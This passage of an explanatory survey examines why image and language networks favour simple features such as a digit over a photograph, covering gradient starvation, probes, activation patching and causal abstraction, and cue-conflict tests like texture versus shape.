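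*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can trigger the effect. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large logits did, because it kept the margin from growing and so left some error that the network could reduce by using the vertical coordinate.

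The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two labels, two interacting features and a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its weights.

In Du's main dataset, starvation should affect only some distinctions. With several labels, training raises the correct label's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other label's logit in proportion to that label's probability. The table shows these pressures for a cat with digit 1, assuming the network makes perfect use of what it has learned.

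| What the network has learned | Cat | Automobile | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| The digit | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle or animal | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the network learns the digit, learning to distinguish cats from automobiles would still reduce the training loss substantially, but learning to distinguish cats from dogs by appearance would not. If the network first learns to tell vehicles from animals, it still needs a way to separate cats from dogs, and the digit is easier to use than the details of the animal. In either order, training puts little pressure on the network to learn how cats and dogs differ in appearance.

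Starvation therefore helps explain why Du's network still used the photograph within each branch. It doesn't show that the network follows a tree, because starvation would also affect a weighted sum trained on the same data. It also doesn't fully explain Shah and colleagues' results. The examples that couldn't be classified from the simple number kept a factor of 0.5, so they still pushed the networks strongly towards learning the slabs, but the networks memorised those examples instead.

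### What each layer contains

Researchers can study the order of computation by fitting probes to each layer of a trained network. They can also use an early readout, which shows which label the network seems to favour at a given layer. One such method, the logit lens, passes an intermediate layer's activations directly to the network's last layer. A variant called the tuned lens first fits a correction for each layer, because layers may represent the same information differently. ResNet-18 would need such a correction because its early layers have a different number of channels from its last one.

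Researchers can also summarise the readouts by an example's prediction depth, the earliest layer from which the readout always matches the network's final label. For a dog with digit 1, a network that followed the digit-first tree in order might first give equal scores to "automobile" and "cat", then settle on "cat". If it recognised the animal first, it might initially split its scores between "cat" and "dog". But a readout trained on Du's familiar pairings could learn to use the digit because it is easy to read, even if the network's later layers don't depend on it.

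The closest published evidence is in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023). Tiwari and Shenoy trained a ResNet-50 on Shah and colleagues' combined images, then froze it and fitted linear probes for the digit and the photograph at different layers. The probes could partly identify the photograph in earlier layers, but later layers suppressed it. The probes could still identify the digit easily, and the network's predictions depended only on the digit.

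A feature can therefore be readable from an early layer and have no effect on the label. Its presence there is unsurprising, because the input already contains the whole photograph. Comparing the network with an untrained one would show how much of the feature's readability in early layers comes from training. The decline in readability in later layers is more informative, but it doesn't show that the digit ruled out any label, since the digit already determines the label in these data.

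Tiwari and Shenoy also tested whether the digit interfered with the network's use of the photograph. They attached a small network to an intermediate layer to find features that predicted the label, and trained the layers below to erase those features. This suppressed the digit in the early layers and made the photograph easier to decode from the later ones. When they tuned the method to favour the photograph, accuracy was 62 per cent with the digits scrambled and 49 per cent, about chance, with the photographs scrambled. The network now relied on the photograph, but predicted the label from it rather poorly.

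The method assumes that networks learn simple features quickly and make them available in early layers. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that these properties don't always go together. In one experiment by Rende and colleagues, for example, a simplified three-layer transformer was trained on artificial sequences in which up to four symbols interacted. It learned relations between two symbols first, then among three, and finally among four, but its last layer changed first, followed by the middle layer and then the first.

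A version with two layers and one input shows why. Let b be the first layer's weight and a the last layer's:

y = ax + a(bx)²

The first term exists because a skip connection carries the input directly to the last layer. When a is close to zero, changing b barely affects the output, but changing a affects it even if b is zero. If both weights start near zero, training therefore changes a first. This means the network learns the simple relation first, although it computes that relation in its last layer.

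### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only a network's last layer shows what information the earlier layers provide to it. In the retraining mentioned earlier, Du used images with every pairing, so the digit no longer helped to predict the label. The table compares the result with that of a network trained on photographs alone. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the accuracy on images whose broad kind the network identified correctly.

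| Network | Right label (%) | Right kind (%) | Right label, given the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 49.24 | 96.83 | 50.9 |
| After retraining | 68.12 | 97.55 | 69.8 |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75 | 98.30 | 89.3 |

All three networks are good at telling vehicles from animals, so almost all of the difference comes from telling cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks. Retraining raised accuracy on these choices to about 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with about 39 points above for the network trained on photographs alone. The activations reaching the last layer therefore supported about half of the normal ability to make these distinctions.

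Before retraining, the digit had overridden this evidence. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) suggest how a last layer can underuse information it receives. They trained a small network on coloured digits and examined the 32 units that feed its last layer. Of these, 26 closely tracked colour and only 4 tracked shape, although shape predicted the label better.

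A feature can have more influence when a network has many copies of it. Suppose colour and shape are equally informative, but the last layer receives d copies of colour and one of shape. Addepalli and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this problem, the classifier with the widest margin between classes gives every input the same weight, 2/(d + 1). With five copies, colour has a total weight of about 1.67 and shape has 0.33. Colour therefore has priority because it counts for more in a weighted sum, not because it rules out any label. When Addepalli and colleagues retrained the last layer with a penalty that favoured using more varied features, accuracy on digits with random colours rose from 59.1 to 64.9 per cent.

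Copying could explain why Du's network followed the digit. It doesn't explain why, even after its last layer was retrained, the network still did much worse than the one trained on photographs. Du suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost some of the information needed to tell cats from dogs. Or the network may never have learned to extract that information because it could rely on the digit instead, as gradient starvation predicts.

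A related experiment shows signs of both. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on images that paired each of ten digits with one class of photograph. At many points during training, they fitted a new last layer to recognise the photographs in randomly paired images. Its accuracy never exceeded about 45 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. It also fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256, so some of the information became harder to use as training continued.

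That fall is small compared with the gap of about 45 points that remained even at the best point in training. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from features that the network never made available to its last layer, not from features that it learned and later forgot. The result doesn't rule out Du's explanation, in which earlier layers extract the information and later layers discard it throughout training. Tiwari and Shenoy's probes give that explanation some support. The accuracies are not directly comparable with Du's, because Tsoy and Konstantinov used ten classes and the digit alone determined the class.

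A control network could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a ResNet-18 on Du's photographs without digits, only to tell vehicles from animals, and then retrain its last layer on all four classes. Its earlier layers would never have needed to tell cats from dogs. If this network also reached about 68 per cent, the lack of need would be enough to explain Du's result. If it did much better, the digit must somehow have made the information harder to recover, and probes at each layer of Du's network could show where.

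## Changing a network's internal state to test the tree

A probe can show that a layer of Du's network contains the digit, but not that later layers use it. To find out whether they do, we have to change what the layer contains and see how the output responds. This kind of experiment, called an intervention, can test the order of computation. If a network works through a tree's questions, changing its answer to one question should have the effect the tree predicts.

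### A tree as a causal hypothesis

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for calculating some of them from others. Du's tree for the main dataset has two variables between the image and the label: the digit (1 or 2) and the kind of object (vehicle or animal). The rule for the label combines them, so digit 1 and "animal" give "cat". If the tree also describes how the network works internally, then one part of the internal state holds the digit, another holds the kind of object, and later layers combine them by the same rule.

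In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test such claims by writing the hypothesis as a causal model, matching its variables to parts of the network's state, and checking the match by swapping states between inputs. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds their sum in one group of units, and then adds the third. To check this, we run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but partway through we replace the group's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

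This swap is called an interchange intervention. The network processes the base input, and the copied state comes from the source input. The swap is also called activation patching, and researchers often use it without a full algorithm in mind, just to find which parts of a network affect an output. For example, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) used patching to trace a text classifier's reliance on misleading names to its first feedforward layer and a few attention heads that directly affect the predicted class.

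If every swap in the network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the causal model, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. It omits most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the effects of these swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other methods in the same terms. One is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever a hypothesis about the network implies this shouldn't matter, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

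A perfect match is rare, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short:

swap accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output) / (swaps tested)

A network can label every input correctly and still fail some swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

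h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and we copy in h₁ from the source (1, 0). The causal model now has two 1s and outputs "yes", but the network's total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "no". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the swap accuracy is 81.25 per cent, even though the network makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs.

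### Two patches on Du's network

For example, suppose the base is a dog with digit 1, which Du's network normally labels "cat", and the source is a truck with digit 2. If we copy only the digit state from the source, the tree's inputs are digit 2 and an animal, so it predicts "dog". If we copy only the vehicle-or-animal state, the inputs are digit 1 and a vehicle, so it predicts "automobile".

If both patches worked, we would know that the network holds the digit and the kind in separable states and that both affect the label. We would not know whether it combines them as a tree or as a weighted sum, because a weighted sum predicts the same two labels. Suppose, as before, that the digit adds 10 points to each of its two labels, and that the photograph adds 3 points to both labels of the right kind and another 2 to the exact class. The table shows the weighted sum's logits after each patch.

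| State copied from the truck with digit 2 | Automobile | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label from both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 5 | 0 | cat |
| Digit | 0 | 3 | 15 | 10 | dog |
| Vehicle or animal | 13 | 10 | 2 | 3 | automobile |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 12 | 13 | truck |

The two accounts give the same label in every case, so swap accuracy based on labels can't distinguish them, but the logits of the losing labels can. When we change the kind from animal to vehicle, the gap between the "dog" and "truck" logits goes from 5 to −1 in the weighted sum, even though digit 1 still makes both labels lose. In a tree with fixed scores for excluded labels, that gap stays the same.

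### A question on the branch not taken

On the main dataset, both branches depend on whether the photograph shows a vehicle or an animal, so no state is relevant to only one branch. The imaginary dataset with coloured borders does have such states, because the label is the object if the digit is 1 and the border colour if the digit is 2. We can take an image of a cat with digit 1 and a blue border, and copy in the border state from an image with a red border.

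Under both accounts, the network should still predict "cat", so we have to record all the logits to tell them apart. As when we repaint the border in the image, the logits for "red" and "blue" should change if the network uses a weighted sum, but not if it uses a strict tree with fixed scores.

Unlike repainting, an internal patch can be repeated at different layers to find out where the border stops mattering. Suppose the network blocks information about the border halfway through when the digit is 1. If we copy in the state for a red border before that point, the network still blocks it. After that point, an image with digit 1 normally has no border state. If we copy one in from an image with digit 2, we bypass the block, and the logits for "red" and "blue" may change.

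| How the network might work | Repaint the border | Patch an early layer | Patch a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | logits change | logits change | logits change |
| Digit blocks the border halfway | no change | no change | logits change |
| Digit selects object or border at the very end | no change | no change | no change |

The last two networks output the same labels as a tree, and repainting the border has no effect on either, but they compute in different orders. The network in the last row identifies the object and the border in parallel, then discards one. The network in the middle row stops processing the border once it has identified the digit, which is closer to answering a tree's questions in sequence. A change in the logits after a late patch therefore doesn't by itself refute the tree.

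On an image with digit 2, the patch should change the label from "blue" to "red"; otherwise we have not found the border state. We should also measure the gap between the "red" and "blue" logits instead of either logit alone, because accidentally carrying over the source's digit would raise both together, whereas changing the border should move them apart. Even if the patch passes both checks, a late patch creates a combination of states that no ordinary image produces, so the network's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

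None of these studies ran such a test on Du's networks. Du measured the networks' labels and retrained the last layer of one network, but did not patch any internal states.

The closest experiment is by Geiger and colleagues, who also used a ResNet-18. Each image had four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the others was the label: the top-right one for 0 to 3, the bottom-left one for 4 to 6, and the bottom-right one for 7 to 9. This rule is a tree whose first answer determines which digit to read next. Geiger and colleagues matched each digit to one quarter of an early layer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training.

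| Training method | Accuracy, training images (%) | Accuracy, test images (%) | Swap accuracy, training images (%) | Swap accuracy, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| With swaps included in training | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |

ResNet-18 can therefore learn this tree in a form that works for new combinations, but it didn't do so with ordinary training. The 88.80 per cent is also weaker evidence of a tree than it looks. The copied states came from just after the first pooling step, where swapping a quarter of the layer is much like pasting a different digit into the picture. Two of the four digits in each image don't affect its label, and swapping either one counts as a success if the predicted label stays the same, even if the other logits change a lot.

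Unlike Du's labels, these labels also rule out a weighted sum, because the top-left digit decides whether each of the others matters.

### Finding the state to change

All of these patches assume that we know where the network holds each answer. A single unit often holds a mixture. Let s be 1 for digit 1 and −1 for digit 2, let k be 1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle, and suppose that two units hold

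u = s + k

v = s − k

The dog with digit 1 gives u = 2 and v = 0, and the truck with digit 2 gives u = −2 and v = 0. If we copy u from the truck to the dog, we change both the digit and the kind. To change only the digit, we must set u to 0 and v to −2. The digit corresponds to a direction in activation space, here the sum of u and v, and we need to find that direction before we can patch it.

The weights of a linear probe give one candidate direction. But Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. The direction may also differ between contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) relates a probe's errors in a new context to how closely the directions for the same concept align across contexts, and reports that these directions seldom align perfectly in realistic settings. In Du's network, a probe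 that separates automobiles from cats under digit 1 might find a different direction from one that separates trucks from dogs under digit 2. We should compare the two directions before treating "vehicle or animal" as a single state.

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a large collection. Because its training rewards accuracy and sparsity regardless of how the directions affect the prediction, it could produce a false tree. In Du's training images, digit 1 and an animal always mean a cat, so one direction for "cat" is a sparser description than one for the digit plus one for the kind of object. The autoencoder could therefore find four directions that look like the leaves of a tree, even if the original network represents the digit and the kind of object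 separately. Training the autoencoder on every pairing of digit and photograph would reduce this risk.

The network's weights are another source of directions to test. Each layer amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition ranks them by strength. But strong directions need not correspond to separate features. If two pixels always have the same brightness, a direction that reads the first pixel and one that reads the second are at right angles but carry the same information, so removing one would leave the feature intact.

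Researchers can also search for the direction that best fits the hypothesis instead of choosing one in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) does this by rotating a group of activations, swapping some of the rotated values, and rotating back. In the example with u and v, a suitable rotation separates s from k. The search adjusts the rotation so that the effects of the swaps match the causal model as often as possible.

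The technique can find structure that is not visible in groups of individual units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Researchers could not match these steps to groups of units, but they found a match after rotating the network's activation space.

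### When every algorithm fits

A search that rewards agreement with a hypothesis might succeed even if the hypothesis is wrong. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet a few conditions, if the matching can be as complicated as needed. The network must give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs and have enough units in a suitable arrangement. The possible inputs must be countable, as digital images are. Each layer must have a different state for every input, and setting that layer's state must be enough to produce any output.

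Under these conditions, the matching can work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their internal states, computes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and selects a state that makes the network give that answer. The matching then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the required output.

This is a serious problem for the tree because the digit-first tree, the kind-first tree and the weighted sum all give the same labels on Du's eight pairings. If a network gave those labels and met the other conditions, each of the three would have a perfect match inside it, and a swap accuracy of 100 per cent would favour none of them.

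Sutter and colleagues also found such matchings in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then chooses the answer. With a flexible neural network as the matching, they reached 100 per cent swap accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible matching was almost perfect at every stage. With a linear matching, swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

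The choice of matching can also change conclusions about the order of computation. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, swaps with a linear matching worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which could suggest that the network had combined the two comparisons by then. But with a flexible matching, the swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer. The same ambiguity would affect an attempt to find the layer where a digit blocks the border.

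One reply is to allow only linear matchings. Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network can easily use information in a linear form. But some networks hold information in other forms, such as the small recurrent networks Geiger and colleagues mention, which store a symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the direction. Sutter and colleagues find the linear assumption plausible in some cases but know of no principled way to decide how flexible the matching should be. They compare this to an older problem with probes, where a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself.

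Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a different reply. They accept that even a contrived match counts as an implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets us control the network's output, but they argue that it explains little unless it also lets us predict what the network will do in new cases. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this some support. A flexible matching fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. Flexible matchings did work on new examples when the names overlapped, so an ordinary held-out test set is not a strong enough check.

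For the tree, this suggests finding the digit, object and border states from patches that should change the label, then holding those states fixed before trying the off-branch patch, so that the search could not have been fitted to the off-branch result. Researchers should also test the states on new photographs and new combinations of features, and repeat the procedure on an untrained ResNet-18. If the untrained network also passed, we should attribute the success to the matching rather than to anything training had produced.

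### Blocking the leading directions and retraining

Another experiment changes what a network can learn. In his 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis used Shah and colleagues' combined images, in which either the digit or the photograph is enough to determine the label.

Yunis trained a four-layer perceptron and found the three strongest input directions of each layer's weights, apart from the last layer's. A new network then started from fresh random weights, with those directions blocked throughout training. After each round, Yunis added three more directions per layer to the blocked list, for up to 50 rounds. If V is a matrix whose columns are the blocked directions, the weights W become

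W(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For example, blocking the direction (1, 0) turns the weights (3, 2) into (0, 2), so the unit can no longer read its first input.

Yunis tested each network by replacing one half of the image with the same half of an image from the other class, while keeping the original label. Because there are only two labels, an error means the network gave the label of the replacement half.

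| Rounds | Error with digits exchanged | Error with photographs exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Early | nearly 100% | about the same as on ordinary test images |
| Late | below 50% | above 60% |

The early networks followed the digit almost every time. Networks from later rounds usually followed the photograph, though far less consistently. They also made more errors on ordinary test images, as we would expect when a network has to rely on the harder feature.

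In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits. The next networks relied on finer and finer details of the digits' strokes, and the photograph became prominent only after many rounds. Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions relatively larger updates, did not make networks use the photograph when Yunis tried it without blocking.

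In these results, a network that can use either half relies on the digit, and one that can't use the digit's most obvious form uses the digit's finer details before it uses the photograph. This order fits Du's ranking of digits as simpler than photographs, and it doesn't depend on a conflict between the two during training.

But the order appears across a series of networks, each with its own weights. The first network's predictions didn't depend on the photograph at all, so that network wasn't using the digit first and then the photograph. These images also have no branch where the digit leaves the prediction undecided and the photograph could help. A weighted sum would produce the same sequence if it gave most of its weight to the digit until the digit became unavailable.

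The number of rounds before the switch also doesn't reliably measure how strongly networks prefer the digit, because a new network can relearn the same feature in directions that are not blocked. Yunis suspects that this happened in a larger experiment with ResNet-18 and ordinary photographs, where networks from successive rounds were about as similar as networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Combining the features of the networks from successive rounds gave 30.4 per cent accuracy on a new task, compared with 29.8 per cent for the ordinary networks.

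Probe results suggest that blocking affected which information the perceptrons used more than which information they contained. A linear probe on the middle layers of five early networks distinguished automobiles from trucks 65.1 per cent of the time, although those networks' predictions did not depend on the photograph. For five late networks, the figure was 69.3 per cent. To learn how a single network uses the two features, researchers would have to block the digit's directions in a trained network and test it without retraining.

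## Evidence from ordinary image and language models

Researchers know every feature of a dataset they construct. Ordinary photographs and sentences, however, have thousands of overlapping features that nobody designed and that rarely determine a label on their own.

A strict tree rules out very little in ordinary image and language data, because exceptions are common. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per class, and if just one photograph of some fish shows grass, grass no longer excludes that fish. To be useful, the tree has to ignore rare exceptions or treat a class as much less likely instead of excluding it, which brings it closer to a weighted sum.

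### Ten thousand features in an ImageNet model

Fel and colleagues (2024) took the features from the network itself. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 78.9 per cent accuracy and recorded the activations just before the logits, where the network has 2,048 channels. They searched for 10,000 directions, ten per class, whose weighted sums could reproduce the activations for any image. Predictions from the reproduced activations matched the original predictions more than 99 per cent of the time.

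Each direction counts as a feature, and its amount in an image is the feature's value. The researchers named the features afterwards, when they grouped similar directions and examined 30 of the groups. The simplest features by V-information score included colours, lines, sky and watermarks, while the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

To find when each feature appeared, the researchers tested how well a linear probe could read it after each training epoch. More complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was nearly 0.5, so complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

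They also traced the features through the network's residual connections, which copy a block's input and add it to the block's output:

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x))

The first term is the copy and the second is the block's new computation. For the 100 simplest features, the copy carried nearly all the information after the third block. The 100 most complex features built up gradually in both terms. The network therefore computes simple features first. It may just carry them to the last layer and combine them with the others there, so the result doesn't show that a simple feature controls how later layers compute the complex ones.

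The study's closest result to Du's claim concerns importance. Because the last layer is linear, each logit is a sum over the features:

y = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight for that label. A feature's importance is the average size of wᵢzᵢ. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. After 90 epochs, the simpler features were generally more important.

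This average mixes a feature's influence with how often it occurs, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that sky contributes 0.5 to a logit in half of the images, and whiskers contribute 8 in one image in a hundred. Sky then has an importance of 0.25 and whiskers 0.08, but whiskers would easily outweigh sky in an image where they conflict. The study did not test features against each other, so it did not measure which ones take priority.

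Removing the most complex features step by step noticeably lowered accuracy, although each feature had little importance. Both accounts predict this, since complex features could settle the final choice within a branch or add many small pieces of evidence. Most of the features that lowered a logit were simple. This looks a little like exclusion, but each feature subtracts a finite amount that other features can outweigh.

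The sum in the last layer also doesn't rule out a tree, because the branching could happen in earlier layers. To test this, researchers could change a simple feature in an early layer and see whether the values of complex features change.

Lim and colleagues have since split the outputs of other networks into components. One of their datasets was CelebA, celebrity photographs that they labelled by hair colour. In a small convolutional network, the strongest components responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair. They also found that spurious features in real images were less predictive but more available than the features that define the label. Their method writes any network's output as a sum, so the sum isn't evidence against a tree either.

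### Texture against shape

The best-known conflict test on natural images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2018, with 1,280 images and 16 classes. The usual score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 96 per cent for people. If the network always gave texture priority and could recognise the texture in every image, it would score zero. The 22 per cent may mean that the network weighs texture against shape, or only that it could not recognise some of the textures.

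Many of the images are hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ImageNet models could choose from their full set of labels, they gave, on average, the shape's label for 4 per cent of the images and the texture's label for 21 per cent. The shape bias score also doesn't reflect these failures, because a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

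The texture has another advantage in this test because it fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that models scored higher on shape when the texture appeared only inside the object's outline. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which models answered by shape more often as the background texture became fainter.

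These results favour a weighted sum over strict priority, because the object kept its texture and a strict tree could still have used that texture. The evidence is not conclusive, since the average could also change gradually if each image had its own fixed cut-off. As with the faded digit, researchers would need to check whether predictions switch sooner for images with clearer shapes.

Removing a feature from an image gives different results from putting it in conflict with another feature. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed away texture or disrupted shape by shuffling square pieces of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent when large pieces were shuffled. It kept only 28 per cent when small pieces were shuffled, which destroys the shapes of parts such as ears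 and wheels. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62 per cent, and people kept 76 per cent.

A network can stay accurate when texture is removed and still follow texture when it conflicts with shape. Suppose that texture adds 3 points to the label it supports and shape adds 2. In an ordinary photograph, both support the right label, so shape alone is enough after the texture is removed. When they support different labels, the network chooses the one supported by texture, because 3 is more than 2.

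Kim and colleagues' replacement test has a similar limit because it shows shape and texture in separate images, so it can't measure which one has priority when they conflict. The test measures how highly a model ranks the right label for each feature. By this measure, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. The network can therefore read both features about equally well when they appear alone.

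Any ranking also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that models of everyday photographs relied most on shape, models of medical images on colour, and models of satellite and aerial images more on texture. If these models can be described as decision trees, their first splits may use different features.

In another 2025 study, Chang and colleagues asked when simplicity bias is useful. They adjusted its strength in versions of CLIP, then trained them further on image classification. A stronger bias helped with photographs unlike the training images, including pictures from wildlife cameras, while a weaker one helped against most attacks that make tiny changes to an image to mislead the model. Their measure of bias compares sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, so the results don't show whether coarse detail excludes labels or just carries more weight.

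### Conflicts in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes an image through a vision encoder and feeds the result, together with a written question, to a language model. The 2024 study by Gavrikov and colleagues found shape biases between 52.9 and 73.8 per cent when such models chose from a list of labels. With different prompt wordings, one model's shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 per cent. The encoders kept information about both shape and texture, but the language models tended to suppress one of them. This looks like exclusion, although the suppressed feature was not always the same one.

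*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to seven kinds of conflict. In each, two or three features of an image pointed to different objects, and the model had to choose from 16 labels. The table gives the share of answers that followed the first feature in each of five conflicts.

| Conflict | People (%) | Gemma-4-12B (%) | InternVL3.5-8B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
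|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictured object or written word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |
| Foreground or background | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Coarse or fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Left or right | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Phase or amplitude | 97.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

If the models used features in a fixed order and the images were readable, each figure should be near 0 or 100 per cent. Only the last row, for phase and amplitude, fits this pattern. When a picture is split into waves, amplitude is the strength of each wave and phase is the position of its crests. Amplitude alone shows hardly any recognisable object. Even when the prompt asked these three models to use amplitude, at most 2 per cent of their answers followed it, so there was almost no amplitude signal for phase to override.

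In the other conflicts, the feature that decided the prediction varied from image to image, perhaps depending on how clear each object was. A weighted sum explains this more easily than strict priority does. But the test didn't vary the strength of one feature while holding the other fixed, so it can't show at what strength the prediction switches.

The prompt can also reverse the order. Qwen3.5-9B followed the written word in 12.0 per cent of answers when the question was neutral and in 98.5 per cent when the prompt targeted the text. A tree for this model would therefore have to split on the prompt first. Prompts had less effect on other features. Asking about the background raised the share of answers that followed it only from 47.1 to 63.2 per cent.

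Several of the features that prompting did little to promote were hard to decode from the encoder's output with linear probes. Gavrikov and colleagues then trained a few extra inputs to the encoder, leaving the model's weights unchanged. These inputs raised the share of answers that followed a chosen feature to 87 to 99 per cent for foreground, background, coarse detail and fine detail. A feature can therefore have low priority because of what the encoder passes on, as well as how the language model uses it.

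*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* measures weights more directly. This 2026 study gave models an image and a written cue to the same quantity, made the two disagree slightly, and calculated from the answers how much weight each cue had received. The weights should depend on how reliable the cues are. If errors from the image have standard deviation σ_I and errors from the text have σ_T, the ideal weight on the image is

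w = (1/σ_I²) / (1/σ_I² + 1/σ_T²)

For example, if σ_I is 2 and σ_T is 1, the image should get a weight of 0.2. If the image indicates 10 and the text indicates 12, the best answer is 11.6.

The study compared the models' weights with the ideal ones as reliability changed. A slope of 1 means that the two change by the same amount. Two Qwen models had slopes of 0.99, while Phi-4-multimodal had 0.23. Average weights on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. Strict priority would give a weight of 0 or 1 and no gradual response to reliability, so these results are the clearest evidence that recent models weigh their inputs. However, the models answered with a quantity, which allows compromises that a choice between "cat" and "dog" does not. An average weight of 0.4 could also come from a model that follows the image alone in 40 per cent of its answers.

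### When training sentences fit two rules

Researchers have run similar conflict tests on language models. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied RoBERTa, a model that first learns by filling in missing words in a large body of text. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, to classify sentences that fitted two rules at once. One rule used a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The other used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". These simplified sentences show the design:

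| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is chasing a mouse. | yes | yes | training |
| A cat chased a mouse. | no | no | training |
| A cat is chasing a mouse. | yes | no | conflict test |
| A cat chased the mouse. | no | yes | conflict test |

The real sentences also had "-ing" on other verbs, so a model could not succeed just by detecting the ending. Pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features gave 20 combinations. Warstadt and colleagues compared models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words with the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

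Most of the models could learn most of the features when only one feature fitted the labels, but models pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words learned two of the four linguistic features poorly. When a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fitted the labels, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the published model showed a regular preference for the linguistic feature, and it still often used the surface one.

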